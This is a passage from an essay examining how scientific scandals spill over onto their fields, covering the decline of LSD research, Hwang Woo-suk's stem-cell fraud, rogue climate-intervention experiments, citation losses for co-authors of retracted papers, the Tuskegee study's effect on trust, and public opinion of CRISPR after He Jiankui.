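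The New York psychiatrist Harold Abramson had worked with LSD since 1951 and still had a supply. The FDA told him that anyone could sponsor research, but the application required chemical and manufacturing data that he could get only from the drug's maker, the Swiss company Sandoz, which refused to share them. The FDA had the data on file but could not use them for Abramson's application without Sandoz's permission, so it terminated the application in July 1965. An inspector had assured him that it was "just a matter of law". Abramson never resumed his research on patients.

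Sandoz decided in 1963 to supply only hospital research backed by government bodies. Oram thinks the company may have been reacting to the trouble at Harvard, though its reasons are unclear. If so, Leary helped shut out independent researchers like Abramson. However, the number of investigators Sandoz sponsored then rose from 17 to about 70 by 1966, so officially backed research grew in the three years after Harvard dismissed Leary.

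LSD research collapsed in April 1966, when Sandoz withdrew its sponsorship and the number of approved projects dropped to nine. The company blamed the publicity around LSD and the growing black market. But officials had known since late 1965 that Sandoz planned to withdraw because its patent had expired. The FDA, the National Institute of Mental Health and the Veterans Administration then arranged for 12 investigators to keep working while they applied for approval, and the institute took over Sandoz's remaining stock. The historian Steven Novak, one of Oram's critics, argues that Congress deliberately cut off nearly all LSD research in 1966. That is hard to reconcile with the efforts of three federal agencies to keep some of it going.

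The remaining researchers now had to show that the treatment worked, which proved difficult. In a double-blind trial neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, but patients can hardly fail to notice a large dose of LSD. A hospital team at Spring Grove in Maryland tried to get round this by giving some alcoholic patients 450 micrograms and others only 50. After six months, 53% of the high-dose group and 33% of the low-dose group counted as essentially rehabilitated in their drinking. After eighteen months the figures were 54% and 47%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Other trials had worse results, and in 1974 the National Institute of Mental Health reported that LSD had no therapeutic use.

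Researchers disagree somewhat about what these results mean. *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (Oram, 2012) argues that controlled trials suited LSD therapy badly, because the drug was supposed to work through the accompanying psychotherapy, most of which some researchers left out. *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* (Passie and van Elk, 2026), by contrast, reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977 and found that they met the standards of their time fairly well, and that most detected no improvement lasting beyond a few weeks. On either account, funders had a scientific reason to lose interest. Wayne Hall's review, *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, also blames a combination of tighter regulation, disappointing trials, Sandoz's withdrawal, prohibition and a drug industry that did not want to pay.

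Oram points out that amphetamines caused an outcry similar to the one over LSD in the late 1960s, and the same laws targeted them, but doctors went on prescribing them. Controversy alone was not enough to end a drug's medical use. LSD was more vulnerable because it had no approved medical use when the controversy began.

That weakness became permanent in 1970, when Congress placed LSD in Schedule I, the strictest legal category. Schedule I was for drugs that people were likely to abuse and that had no accepted medical use, which in practice meant no FDA approval. Scientists could still apply to study LSD, but they faced extra paperwork, and the drug could leave Schedule I only if someone completed the expensive trials that the category discouraged. In a 1972 survey of readers interested in psychedelics, 81% called red tape a large obstacle. FDA officials replied that hardly anyone applied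 and attributed this to disillusionment, though both explanations could be true.

American research on LSD therapy ended in 1976, and other countries showed little sign of taking it over, since Sandoz had stopped distributing the drug worldwide. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of how people feel in the weeks after taking a psychedelic, found seven suitable papers from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998 and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. Its subject is narrow, but a 27-year gap is striking. Philanthropists paid for most of the later revival, and Passie and van Elk cite a finding that the National Institutes of Health funded no clinical trials of psychedelics between 2006 and 2020.

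The treatments are now close to the market. On 9 November 2026 the company Compass Pathways completed its application to sell psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms, for depression that other treatments have not relieved. It would be the first classic psychedelic the FDA has approved, according to Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*. Usona, a non-profit, has reportedly also applied (Parrish (2026), *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*). Both may wait longer than they expected, because the FDA has reportedly shelved its fast-track scheme (Psychiatric Times' *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin* (2026)).

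Leary helped to make LSD notorious, which gave Sandoz a reason to leave and Congress a reason to legislate. Stigma may well explain some of the long lull in research after 1976. But if Leary had stayed sober and kept his job, the 1962 law would still have passed, the patent would still have expired, and the trial results would still have been weak. He did not start the decline, but he probably made it deeper and longer.

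### Stem-cell research after Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang Woo-suk's fraud is a simpler case because it concerned whether a result was true. In *Science* in 2004 and 2005, he claimed to have cloned human embryos and derived eleven lines of stem cells from them (Embryo Project Encyclopedia). Such cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and doctors hoped to use them to grow replacements matched to a patient. In November 2005, he admitted that two junior scientists in his laboratory had donated eggs for the research, which he had denied the year before (Pincock, *Hwang admits ethics lapses*). Investigators then found that he had fabricated much of the data. *Science* retracted both papers, and prosecutors charged him in May 2006 (EBSCO, *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells*).

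South Korea cut its investment in stem-cell research for five years, according to Azoulay and colleagues, and some researchers around the world left the field while others moved to related work with firmer foundations. But *Between fraud and hope*, a study of Korean stem-cell science after the affair, found only a temporary halt in publications in international journals. Perhaps the cut was milder than it sounds, or other money and work already under way kept the laboratories going. Korea's government also tightened its rules on research ethics, which the egg donations alone would have justified.

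Chris Shaw, a neurologist at King's College London with a licence to clone human embryos, said Hwang's fraud had "set us back several years". He compared Hwang to a climber who sends home a photograph of himself on the wrong mountain, and added that Everest was still there to climb (BioEdge's *HWANG IN DISGRACE*). Much of the setback he described came from the false papers rather than from their exposure.

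The scandal may also have briefly set back research by discrediting a real finding. An egg can sometimes start to develop without sperm, a process called parthenogenesis, and stem cells can come from the result. According to a comment in Alzforum's *Science Retracts Stem Cell Papers, Fallout Continues*, Hwang's team could not rule out that its supposed clone had arisen in this way. In late 2007 Harvard researchers published definitive evidence that some of the Korean team's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of making stem cells. Azoulay and colleagues say that scientists took several years to explore the possibility, though less than two years passed between the retraction and the Harvard paper.

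By then researchers had an alternative to cloning. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary body cells, first from mice and then from people, into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Many researchers would have switched to this method whatever Hwang had done. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon finally produced stem cells from cloned human embryos. Hwang may have delayed that result, but stem-cell research as a whole never stopped.

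### Climate intervention after Haida Gwaii and Make Sunsets

Some scientists study ways to counteract global warming. One idea is to fertilise the ocean with iron, so that plankton bloom, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep sea when they die. Another is to release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Both ideas have provoked strong opposition, and in each case an entrepreneur went ahead without the support of most researchers.

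In July 2012 a company owned by a Haida village in British Columbia, working with the American businessman Russ George, scattered about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands. It hoped to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Scientists widely condemned the project when the news came out that October. A year later the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment that would allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research with a permit. More than a decade later, too few countries had accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

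Scientists studying ocean fertilisation had already stopped running large iron experiments at sea before George acted, and no scientific team ran another in the years that followed. They had carried out about a dozen such experiments between 1993 and 2009. The last, an Indian and German expedition, went ahead only after protests and a government review, and its results were disappointing because small animals ate the plankton and little carbon sank. In 2008, parties to two treaties had also called for limits on fertilisation outside research. George was partly responsible for that earlier reaction, since another company of his had announced a similar plan near the Galápagos in 2007. In the 2020s an international group of oceanographers began planning new trials.

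In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two weather balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without seeking permission or measuring the effect. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. After the launches became public, Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. The company moved its launches to the United States and went on selling "cooling credits".

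Opposition had stopped better-known experiments before Make Sunsets became known. British scientists cancelled a test with a balloon and a hose in May 2012, partly over a patent dispute. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a test flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and it abandoned the whole project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, ended a trial that sprayed sea salt into the air, after the organisers had not told the city about it in advance. Tennessee and Florida have since banned climate intervention outright, with much support from people who believe that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on them. Make Sunsets' balloons may have added to the suspicion, but it is hard to name a serious experiment that they stopped. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling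 the climate, including small outdoor tests.

Neither entrepreneur was clearly an insider. George was a businessman, and the founder of Make Sunsets had no background in atmospheric science, so researchers could disown them more easily than geneticists could disown He Jiankui.

### What the long declines had in common

| Act | Restriction | Length of decline | Rival causes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
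| Undisclosed risks in the trial that killed Gelsinger, 1999 | FDA suspended research at Wilson's institute and barred him from trials | Nine years between peaks in new trials | Leukaemia cases, weak results | Safer vectors from 2007; approvals in 2012 and 2017 |
| Leary's drug use with colleagues and students, to 1963 | None aimed at research; general drug laws from 1965 | About 25 years with almost no clinical research | 1962 drug law, Sandoz's withdrawal, disappointing trials | Revival from about 1999; applications for approval in 2026 |
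| Hwang's fabricated data, 2004–2005 | South Korea cut investment for five years and tightened ethics rules | Short halt in Korean papers; under two years for parthenogenesis | A new method that needed no embryos | Harvard result in 2007; cloned stem cells in 2013 |
| Iron off Haida Gwaii, 2012 | Treaty amendment, not in force | None clearly due to the act | Experiments had ended in 2009 after poor results and protests | New trials planned in the 2020s |
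| Make Sunsets balloons, 2022 | Mexico announced a ban | None visible | Earlier local opposition, fear of secret spraying | British public funding in 2025 |

The two long declines happened in fields where the treatment itself was unsafe or unproven. Gene therapists had to find safer viruses and psychiatrists had to show that LSD helped, and neither could do so quickly. Stem-cell researchers, by contrast, soon had another way to reach the same goal.

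Two further weaknesses may explain why psychedelic research declined for so much longer than gene therapy did. It depended on one company, so a single commercial decision could end most of the country's projects within weeks. The 1970 restriction also had no end date, and nobody had to defend it again. By contrast, officials lifted the FDA's 2003 halt on gene therapy trials within months, after an expert committee had discussed safeguards.

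These patterns are suggestive at best, since they come from four cases chosen for their notoriety. Other fields may have relied on a single supplier or faced an open-ended ban and still survived a similar scandal without trouble. Without more comparisons like the one between LSD and amphetamines, nobody can say how much each weakness matters.

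## Do colleagues and newcomers leave a tainted field?

A field can shrink after a scandal because established researchers leave or because students who would have joined choose another field. In their study of retractions, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues could not determine where researchers went when they abandoned a discredited topic. Studies of individual careers, which offer more direct evidence, show that people linked to a wrongdoer lose standing and that the least established usually lose most. It is much less clear that innocent colleagues then leave, and the evidence on newcomers is mostly about what they said they would do.

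### Authors of retracted papers

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) followed 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had each signed at least one retracted paper with unreliable findings. They counted citations to papers the scientists had published before the retraction, excluding papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, so that a general retreat from the topic would not be mistaken for a judgement on the scientist. The comparison group was 759 scientists with neighbouring articles in the same journal issues. After a retraction, citations to the scientists' older, unrelated papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the gap grew over time.

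Only 24 of these 376 scientists had clearly been blamed, because the study excluded students, postdocs and technicians, who were usually the ones blamed when anyone singled out an author. A laboratory head who overlooks invented data bears some responsibility, but much of this penalty fell on people nobody had shown to be dishonest.

Authors lost 17.6% of their citations after a retraction for misconduct and 8.2% after one for an honest mistake. In the earlier study by Lu, Jin and colleagues, which Clancy describes in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, authors who reported the problem themselves had no detectable loss of citations to their other work. About 22% of retractions were self-reported.

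Fame mattered only in cases of misconduct. The most-cited quarter of scientists lost nearly 20% after misconduct, while the other groups had smaller and broadly similar losses. The study shows fairly convincingly that famous scientists lose more from misconduct than from a mistake, but less convincingly that they lose more than obscure scientists also involved in misconduct.

### Why less eminent co-authors lose more

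Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The reverse Matthew effect*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared co-authors of the same retracted paper, and the less eminent ones bore most of the loss. According to Clancy, authors in the top tenth by publications or citations lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost a significant number. Some junior authors' careers ended abruptly.

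Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger usually followed one senior scientist per paper and compared that person with senior scientists elsewhere, while Jin's team compared members of the same group. Jin's team also excluded self-reported errors and the major frauds that led to many retractions at once.

A simple model in *The Career Effects of Scandal* shows how the same reasoning by colleagues could produce both results. Suppose colleagues think a scientist is reliable with probability *p*, and that retractions happen α times as often to unreliable scientists as to reliable ones. After one retraction, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers *p* to

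*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

The table works this out for a scientist whom colleagues are unsure about and for one they trust.

| Belief before the retraction | After weak evidence (α = 2) | After strong evidence (α = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 4% |
| 90% | 82% | 26% |

When the evidence against a trusted scientist is weak, colleagues mostly put the retraction down to bad luck. That scientist loses 8 percentage points, while a less known one loses 17. Proven fraud is stronger evidence, and with it "the mighty fall further", as Bonatti put it in MIT News' *How retractions hurt scientists' credibility*. The trusted scientist then loses 64 points and the less known one loses 46.

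This model attributes the penalty entirely to learning, but one finding does not fit. If misconduct revealed more about a scientist than a mistake does, and eminent scientists were more reliable, misconduct should cause a smaller share of their retractions than of other scientists' retractions, but the share is about the same for both groups. Colleagues may therefore overreact to fraud by famous scientists, or they may hear about it more often. They may also be punishing the offender to deter others. The citation data cannot separate these explanations.

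Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that researchers often stop publishing after one of their papers is retracted, particularly if they have little experience. The field may be better off without those who were responsible for the faults, but it is harmed by losing a junior author who had trusted a colleague's data. Publication records don't show who was at fault.

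### Former collaborators who had no part in it

The best evidence on innocent colleagues comes from Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*. They used 36 cases of misconduct that the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations into NIH-funded research, made public between 1993 and 2008. They compared 856 scientists who had published with one of the culprits in the previous five years, but had not worked on the papers involved in the misconduct, with 1,149 scientists who had published with the author of a paper funded by a similar NIH grant. They excluded everything the collaborators had written with the culprit.

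After the misconduct became official, the collaborators' papers received 8–9% fewer citations than those of the comparison group. As with retractions, collaborators with little reputation of their own lost the most. The least-cited quarter lost 34% and the next quarter 20%, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss.

The collaborators kept publishing at about the same rate as before, so they do not seem to have left science in large numbers. They could have moved to other topics, which a count of papers would not show. The culprits did leave more often, with 21% publishing nothing in the three years after the findings, compared with 5% in the three years before.

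Hussinger and Pellens attribute the lost citations to stigma by association. They told Retraction Watch (*Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, 2017) that the result is causal "as long as we believe in the assumptions of our statistical models". Stigma probably explains some of the 8–9% loss, but perhaps not all of it. The loss began in the year before the Office of Research Integrity published its findings. Rumours could explain this, since an investigation takes about half a year, but so could a decline that had already begun. Former collaborators also tend to work on similar topics to the culprit, and Azoulay, Furman and colleagues found that even strangers working on a discredited topic lost 5.7% of their citations. Hussinger and Pellens also included papers that the collaborators wrote after the scandal. Those papers may have been less interesting if a scientist had lost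 a useful partner or had to start a new project, and readers would then have cited them less without any prejudice against the author.

A loss of this size matters most if people lose jobs because of it, and there is very little evidence on whether they do. Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, recounts that a scientist named Stevens was looking for a post when his mentor, the Harvard psychologist Marc Hauser, was found guilty of misconduct. None of their joint papers was at fault, but Stevens struggled to find work, and at least one employer discussed the Hauser affair and then did not interview him. He may have been right that the affair was the reason, although many good candidates fail to get interviews.

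The closest thing to systematic hiring data is a study, cited by Hussinger and Pellens, of the Red Scare, when Hollywood studios blacklisted suspected communists. Actors who had merely worked with someone on the blacklist were significantly less likely to get film roles. So employers can penalise people for an association that was harmless when they formed it. But the studios were under intense political pressure that a university department hiring a biologist usually doesn't face.

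### What students and postdocs said about virology

Newcomers have invested less in a field than collaborators have, and can avoid it before anyone associates them with it. The main evidence on newcomers concerns virology. After the American funding pause began in October 2014, the virologist Julie Pfeiffer polled graduate students and postdocs on whether the debate and the pause had changed their plans, and published the results in the journal *mBio* in January 2015.

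In *Additional Interview Data*, Meyer and Casagrande (2016) report that more than a quarter of respondents said they were less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in future, 5% said they were more likely, and half had not changed their plans. Roughly another 15% did not intend to study viruses at all. Excluding them, about three in ten potential recruits had become less interested.

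These answers can't show how many people left. The poll was informal and respondents chose whether to take part, so people angry or worried about the pause had more reason to answer. "Less likely" could mean anything from a slight doubt to a firm decision. The poll also came within about three months of the pause, when nobody knew how long the pause would last. Finding out who left would have required following the same students for several years and comparing them with students in a field without a pause.

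A much larger survey has some of the same problems. In early 2025, after major changes to American science funding, researchers invited more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs to answer six questions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). *Before the Exodus?* reports the answers of 916 young biomedical scientists. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled, in the same questionnaire, expecting to stay six months earlier. Their present worries may have made them remember their earlier outlook as better than it was. This survey, too, measured intentions rather than departures. The shock was also a threat to funding rather than a scandal, so we can infer little about stigma from the size of the fall.

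The virology pause directly affected few people. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* found that the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases had sent letters about the pause to at least 14 institutions, covering 18 grants or contracts. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year alone. If close to a quarter of young researchers became warier, most of them must have been reacting to what might happen to their own work later.

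Meyer and Casagrande's interviews support this explanation. Their firm, Gryphon Scientific, interviewed 86 students, laboratory heads, officials, company representatives and others for its assessment of gain-of-function research. Some virologists were determined to stay whatever the government decided. Many others said the dispute had made them much less keen to study these viruses, even without the contested methods. A pause could delay a doctorate or ruin a small laboratory with only one line of work. Several laboratory heads would not give trainees gain-of-function projects, and several were reluctant to hire postdocs. Some postdocs were considering jobs abroad.

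The interviewees had an obvious interest in persuading the government to write lenient rules, and much of what they told Gryphon was prediction, but they also described changes that had already happened. Several institutions had fewer trainees than before the controversy grew in 2012. The manager of one high-containment laboratory used to spend 70% of her time training people to work there. By the time of the interview she spent about 5%, because new researchers had stopped joining.

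That is a large fall, but it happened in a single laboratory, and the controversy was not the only possible cause. Young scientists also told Gryphon that they planned to give up work on dangerous pathogens because existing safety rules required so much paperwork, and research money was already scarce. Postdocs feared that universities would prefer candidates from less controversial fields, but Meyer and Casagrande point out that they had not interviewed anyone on a hiring committee who could confirm this.

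Nobody seems to have published enrolment or hiring figures that compare a scandal-hit field with a similar one over the same years. This is a serious gap for gene editing, where the growth in CRISPR trials after 2018 shows that the field found enough people, but some good students may still have gone elsewhere. In psychology, research on social priming, the study of how subtle cues affect behaviour, appeared to decline rapidly after many results failed to replicate, but Clancy could find only anecdotal evidence of this. Even if better data confirmed the decline, it would probably be a learning effect, since researchers had good reason to lose confidence in the results.

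### Do partners cut ties?

Companies seem to become more cautious about choosing partners, as Jiao and colleagues found among Chinese firms after retractions at universities. One virologist told Gryphon that a biotechnology company, worried about its public image, had paused every joint study that the public might mistake for gain-of-function research, including studies that the government had explicitly exempted from its pause. This example rests on one person's account.

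Institutions can make much larger changes. In 2014 journals retracted two papers from the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, because of misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens report that the centre then changed directors and lost 40% of its budget, and that half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved elsewhere. Many people uninvolved in the papers must have had to find new colleagues or jobs. The reorganisation of one centre does not show that scientists elsewhere avoided the field.

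Individual scientists may also distance themselves from a disgraced colleague. When scientists were accused of sexual misconduct, for example, their co-authors cited them less. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*, a summary of research on 210 accused scientists, adds that the closest male peers reduced their citations particularly sharply. These peers may have feared guilt by association, or they may have known more about the accusations. Citations are a poor measure of collaboration, since two people can stop citing each other and still share equipment, or the reverse.

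It is even harder to tell whether researchers share less data or material after a scandal. Gryphon's interviewees said many colleagues were reluctant to defend gain-of-function research in public, and The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* later described funding for work on dangerous pathogens as drying up. Neither source measures sharing between laboratories.

The evidence is slightly better on one kind of information, warnings about a colleague's misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens argue that scientists have little reason to report a collaborator if they expect to share the blame. They also cite a survey of whistleblowers and people cleared by investigators. The whistleblowers fared worse than the accused during the investigations, although both groups reported only limited long-term effects. Such fears could have given He Jiankui's confidants another reason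 to keep quiet, though none is known to have said so.

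## Do the public and research participants lose trust?

Someone who hears that a scientist abused research subjects might stop trusting that scientist, others in the same field, the technique they use, or science and medicine in general. A person could despise He Jiankui and still accept a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, or trust the treatment but not the clinic that offers it.

What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. It is easy to tell an interviewer that you distrust researchers, and many people who do so probably still take the pills their doctor prescribes. Behaviour is a better guide to harm, but it can change for reasons other than trust, since people also avoid doctors because of cost, distance or bad treatment.

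### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began following about 600 black men in Macon County, Alabama, to observe untreated syphilis. About two-thirds of the men had the disease. Most were poor, and the service offered them medical examinations, hot meals and burial money. The doctors told them they had "bad blood", and most believed they were getting treatment. The researchers withheld penicillin after it became available, although White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points to published tables showing that some of the men received it. By the time the study ended in 1972, 28 men had died directly of syphilis, 40 wives had caught it and 19 children had been born with it, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005).

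The study was never secret. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the researchers had published updates in a medical journal. The scandal began only when a newspaper ran the story in 1972, forty years after the study started. Because the publicity was sudden, it is possible to compare people's behaviour before and after the story ran.

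Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, made this comparison for people aged 45 to 74, and a journal published their final version in 2018. They examined how black men's use of health care and death rates changed after 1972, compared with white men and, separately, with black women. They then tested whether the difference grew more in places closer to Macon County, on the assumption that men there would identify more with the victims. In simplified form, their model is

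outcome = β × (closeness × after 1972 × black man) + controls

Here β is the extra change among black men for every 1,000 kilometres closer to Tuskegee. The controls remove anything that affected black men equally across the country in a given year, or both groups equally in a given place and year. β would be misleading only if some other change after 1972 affected older black men more than the comparison group and was stronger near Tuskegee.

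| Change per 1,000 km closer to Tuskegee | Black men compared with white men | Black men compared with black women |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient contacts with a doctor, per year | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a year | −2.5 percentage points | −1.7 percentage points |
| Death rate, all causes | +4% | +9% |
| Death rate, chronic diseases | +7% | +11% |

Black men who did go into hospital stayed longer, perhaps because they had waited until they were sicker. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would be about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980.

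Several checks support their explanation. Black women's use of doctors showed no such pattern when compared with white women's, and neither did black boys'. Black men near Tuskegee did not go to the dentist less often or die more often from violence. Black men who had never served in the armed forces reacted more strongly than black veterans, who had already had routine contact with doctors.

### Did the disclosure really shorten lives?

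In The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016), the columnist Aaron Carroll raised three doubts. He found it hard to believe that black men would not have shared their fears with black women, who showed no effect. He also noted that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where health care could have worsened for other reasons. Finally, black men may have seen doctors less because the medical system turned them away, rather than because they distrusted it.

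The doubt about women partly weakens the other two. If southern hospitals had become less welcoming to black patients generally, black women should have suffered too, so the barrier would have to be one that mainly affected men. Alsan and Wanamaker addressed the doubt about geography by repeating the analysis within the South alone. The effect on deaths was slightly larger there, while the effect on doctor visits was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

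Another of their tests provides less support than it may seem to. They reran the analysis of doctor visits 49 times, each time measuring distance from a different state instead of from Tuskegee. The Tuskegee result was stronger than 92% of the others, so about four states with no connection to the Tuskegee study produced a result at least as strong.

The study also has no measure of trust from before 1972, because the survey it uses had no questions about doctors until 1998. By then, black men who lived closer to Tuskegee distrusted doctors more, but they may already have done so before 1972.

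The harshest published criticism is by the economist Robert Kaestner. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), he reassessed the data and concluded that the original analysis rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and gave no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised black men's mortality. He does accept that such an abuse could plausibly have created mistrust.

The disclosure probably led some older black men to avoid doctors, since the timing, the place and the group affected all fit. The estimate of 1.5 years of life lost is much less certain. The method measures only how much more black men near Tuskegee changed than those far away, so a national total also depends on an assumption about how much the men far away changed. Even a modest effect would be a serious spillover, because most of the doctors these men avoided had nothing to do with the study, and the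 men who went without care were not to blame for it.

*The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2024) used a similar approach for Covid-19 vaccination. The vaccination gap between communities with many and few black residents narrowed more slowly in counties closer to Tuskegee, which the paper attributes to lingering mistrust. After half a century, however, those counties could differ from the rest of the country in many other ways.

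### Are people less willing to join research?

Many doctors and researchers believe that Tuskegee made black Americans reluctant to take part in medical studies. *There's not enough studies* reports on interviews with black cancer patients and their relatives, 35 of whom mentioned Tuskegee or other past abuses as a possible barrier to taking part in research. Some thought younger people worried less about this history. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, if an undemanding one, and they were partly explaining why others might refuse.

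In surveys, black Americans say they are somewhat less willing than white Americans to take part in clinical research. Between 2011 and 2021, 58% of black respondents and 65% of white respondents said they would probably join a study that required them to take medicine, according to *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research*.

The difference is smaller in some studies of whether people actually consent to research. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* collected 20 studies that together invited more than 70,000 people and recorded who agreed. In the studies that did not test a treatment, 82.2% of African Americans consented, against 83.5% of non-Hispanic white people. In a national health survey in 2011–2012, black participants were about as likely as white ones to let researchers store their samples (*Consent to Specimen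 Storage and Continuing Studies by Race and Ethnicity*). Earlier studies found lower consent among black people, and the recruiters in this survey may have worked unusually hard to win their trust.

These figures do not prove that distrust is harmless. Giving a blood sample is a smaller commitment than taking an experimental drug. Consent rates also leave out people whom researchers never asked, and people who avoid clinics are seldom asked. A scandal could therefore reduce participation without changing the share of invited people who say yes. But if few black people take part in a study, the researchers should check whether they invited many before blaming Tuskegee.

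It is also unclear how many people have the study itself in mind. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reports a telephone survey of 1,162 adults in Baltimore, New York and San Juan, decades after the 1972 disclosure. Only 11.5% of black respondents could identify the study without help, and 37% could when prompted. People could still have picked up a general wariness from parents or neighbours who remembered the disclosure. Susan Reverby, a historian of the study, told Carroll that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. If so, some of the distrust that researchers attribute to the study may come from how doctors treat black patients now.

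### Opinion of gene editing around November 2018

Before the edited babies, the public already distinguished between uses of gene editing. Braun and Meacham report that people tended to view the technique positively when it promised to treat disease, and were more concerned when it might be used for enhancement. *A Q methodology study on divergent perspectives on CRISPR-Cas9 in the Netherlands* summarises American data in which more than half of respondents supported genetic therapy even when descendants would inherit the change, but only a small group supported heritable enhancement.

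A survey that asked the same questions shortly before and after November 2018 would best show how the scandal changed these views, but none seems to be available. The closest substitute is *Assessing Public Opinion on CRISPR-Cas9* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which collected every English-language tweet that mentioned CRISPR between January 2013 and May 2019. Paid workers labelled a sample as positive, negative or neutral, and a language model trained on those labels classified about 1.3 million relevant tweets.

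Slightly more than half of the tweets were positive and only 7.5% were negative. From mid-2015, when there were enough tweets to follow opinion closely, positive tweets averaged 85% of those that took a side. This share fell by about three percentage points a year. The decline began before the scandal, with sharp negative spikes from 2017 and another in July 2018, when a study warned of serious side effects.

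He Jiankui's announcement set off more tweets about CRISPR than any other event in the period, and many were hostile. Tweets about editing humans became less positive in the following months, while those about animals and plants stayed mostly favourable. So the scandal did not turn Twitter users against CRISPR in general, at least in the first six months. It may not have turned them against editing humans either, because a tweet calling He Jiankui reckless counts as negative even if its writer supports the technique.

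One sign of a wider effect came in February 2019, when people began sharing a 2017 story about biohackers who had encoded malicious software in a strand of DNA. The response was much more negative than in 2017, and sentiment fell to its lowest point in the whole record, lower than after the news of the edited babies. Müller and colleagues infer that events in between had made people more suspicious. But the people tweeting about CRISPR in early 2019 may have been different from those in 2017, since a famous scandal attracts people who had never discussed the subject.

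The measurements are also rough. The workers who labelled the tweets often disagreed about whether one was positive or negative, and the model was worst at recognising negative ones. Twitter users do not represent the public. The data show a burst of anger in November 2018, but not how long it lasted or whether anyone refused a treatment because of it.

### Can explanations and reforms restore trust?

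Experiments can test this more directly because researchers randomly assign who hears the bad news. The best-known experiments concern psychology, where many published findings did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the studies. In *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens (2018) divided 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, into groups and gave each group different information. One group learned about the failed replications, another also learned about questionable research practices, and another learned about both problems and the reforms psychologists had proposed. A control group learned about none of these.

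All three informed groups trusted past psychological research less than the control group did. Only the group that had heard about reforms also trusted future research less than the control group did. Hearing about the reforms did not visibly help, but this result does not show that announcing reforms lowers trust further, because that group's trust in future research did not differ significantly from that of the other two informed groups.

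Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich (2020) similarly found, in the five studies of *No Replication, No Trust?*, that people trusted psychology less after learning that few of its findings replicate. They then tried three remedies: describing how research had become more transparent, explaining why so few findings had replicated, and reporting that replication rates had since recovered. None significantly restored trust, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

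These results may not apply to a scandal. Most failed replications involve no fraud and injure nobody, and the participants reported their trust soon after reading a short text. The remedies unsurprisingly had little effect, since a stranger who reads that a profession has reformed has only the profession's word for it and might reasonably wait for evidence.

### When distrust is justified

People who learn that many psychological findings do not replicate should trust those findings less. Restoring their trust to its old level would mean persuading them of something false. The men at Tuskegee suffered because they trusted doctors who were deceiving them. *Black women in HIV research* describes black people's mistrust of medicine as justified by a long history of abuse, even though that mistrust keeps some of them out of research.

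Justified distrust can still do harm if people extend it too far. A man in Alabama in 1973 had strong reasons to refuse to join a Public Health Service study. He had weaker reasons to avoid a local doctor who could have treated his high blood pressure, although he could not easily tell which doctors were honest. If he stayed away, what the Public Health Service had done harmed both him and the honest doctors.

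A field should therefore aim for trust that matches how its members behave. Braun and Meacham make a related point about gene editing. They think whether the institutions that oversee research still deserve trust is more important than He Jiankui's own misconduct. The death in Shanghai suggests they are right, since the hospital's ethics committee had let the trial go ahead on thin safety evidence. A campaign to raise confidence in such committees would have made it easier to recruit other families without making them any safer. Where committees do check the evidence and stop bad trials, the same campaign could help patients who would otherwise refuse a good treatment.

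## Which responses have limited the damage?

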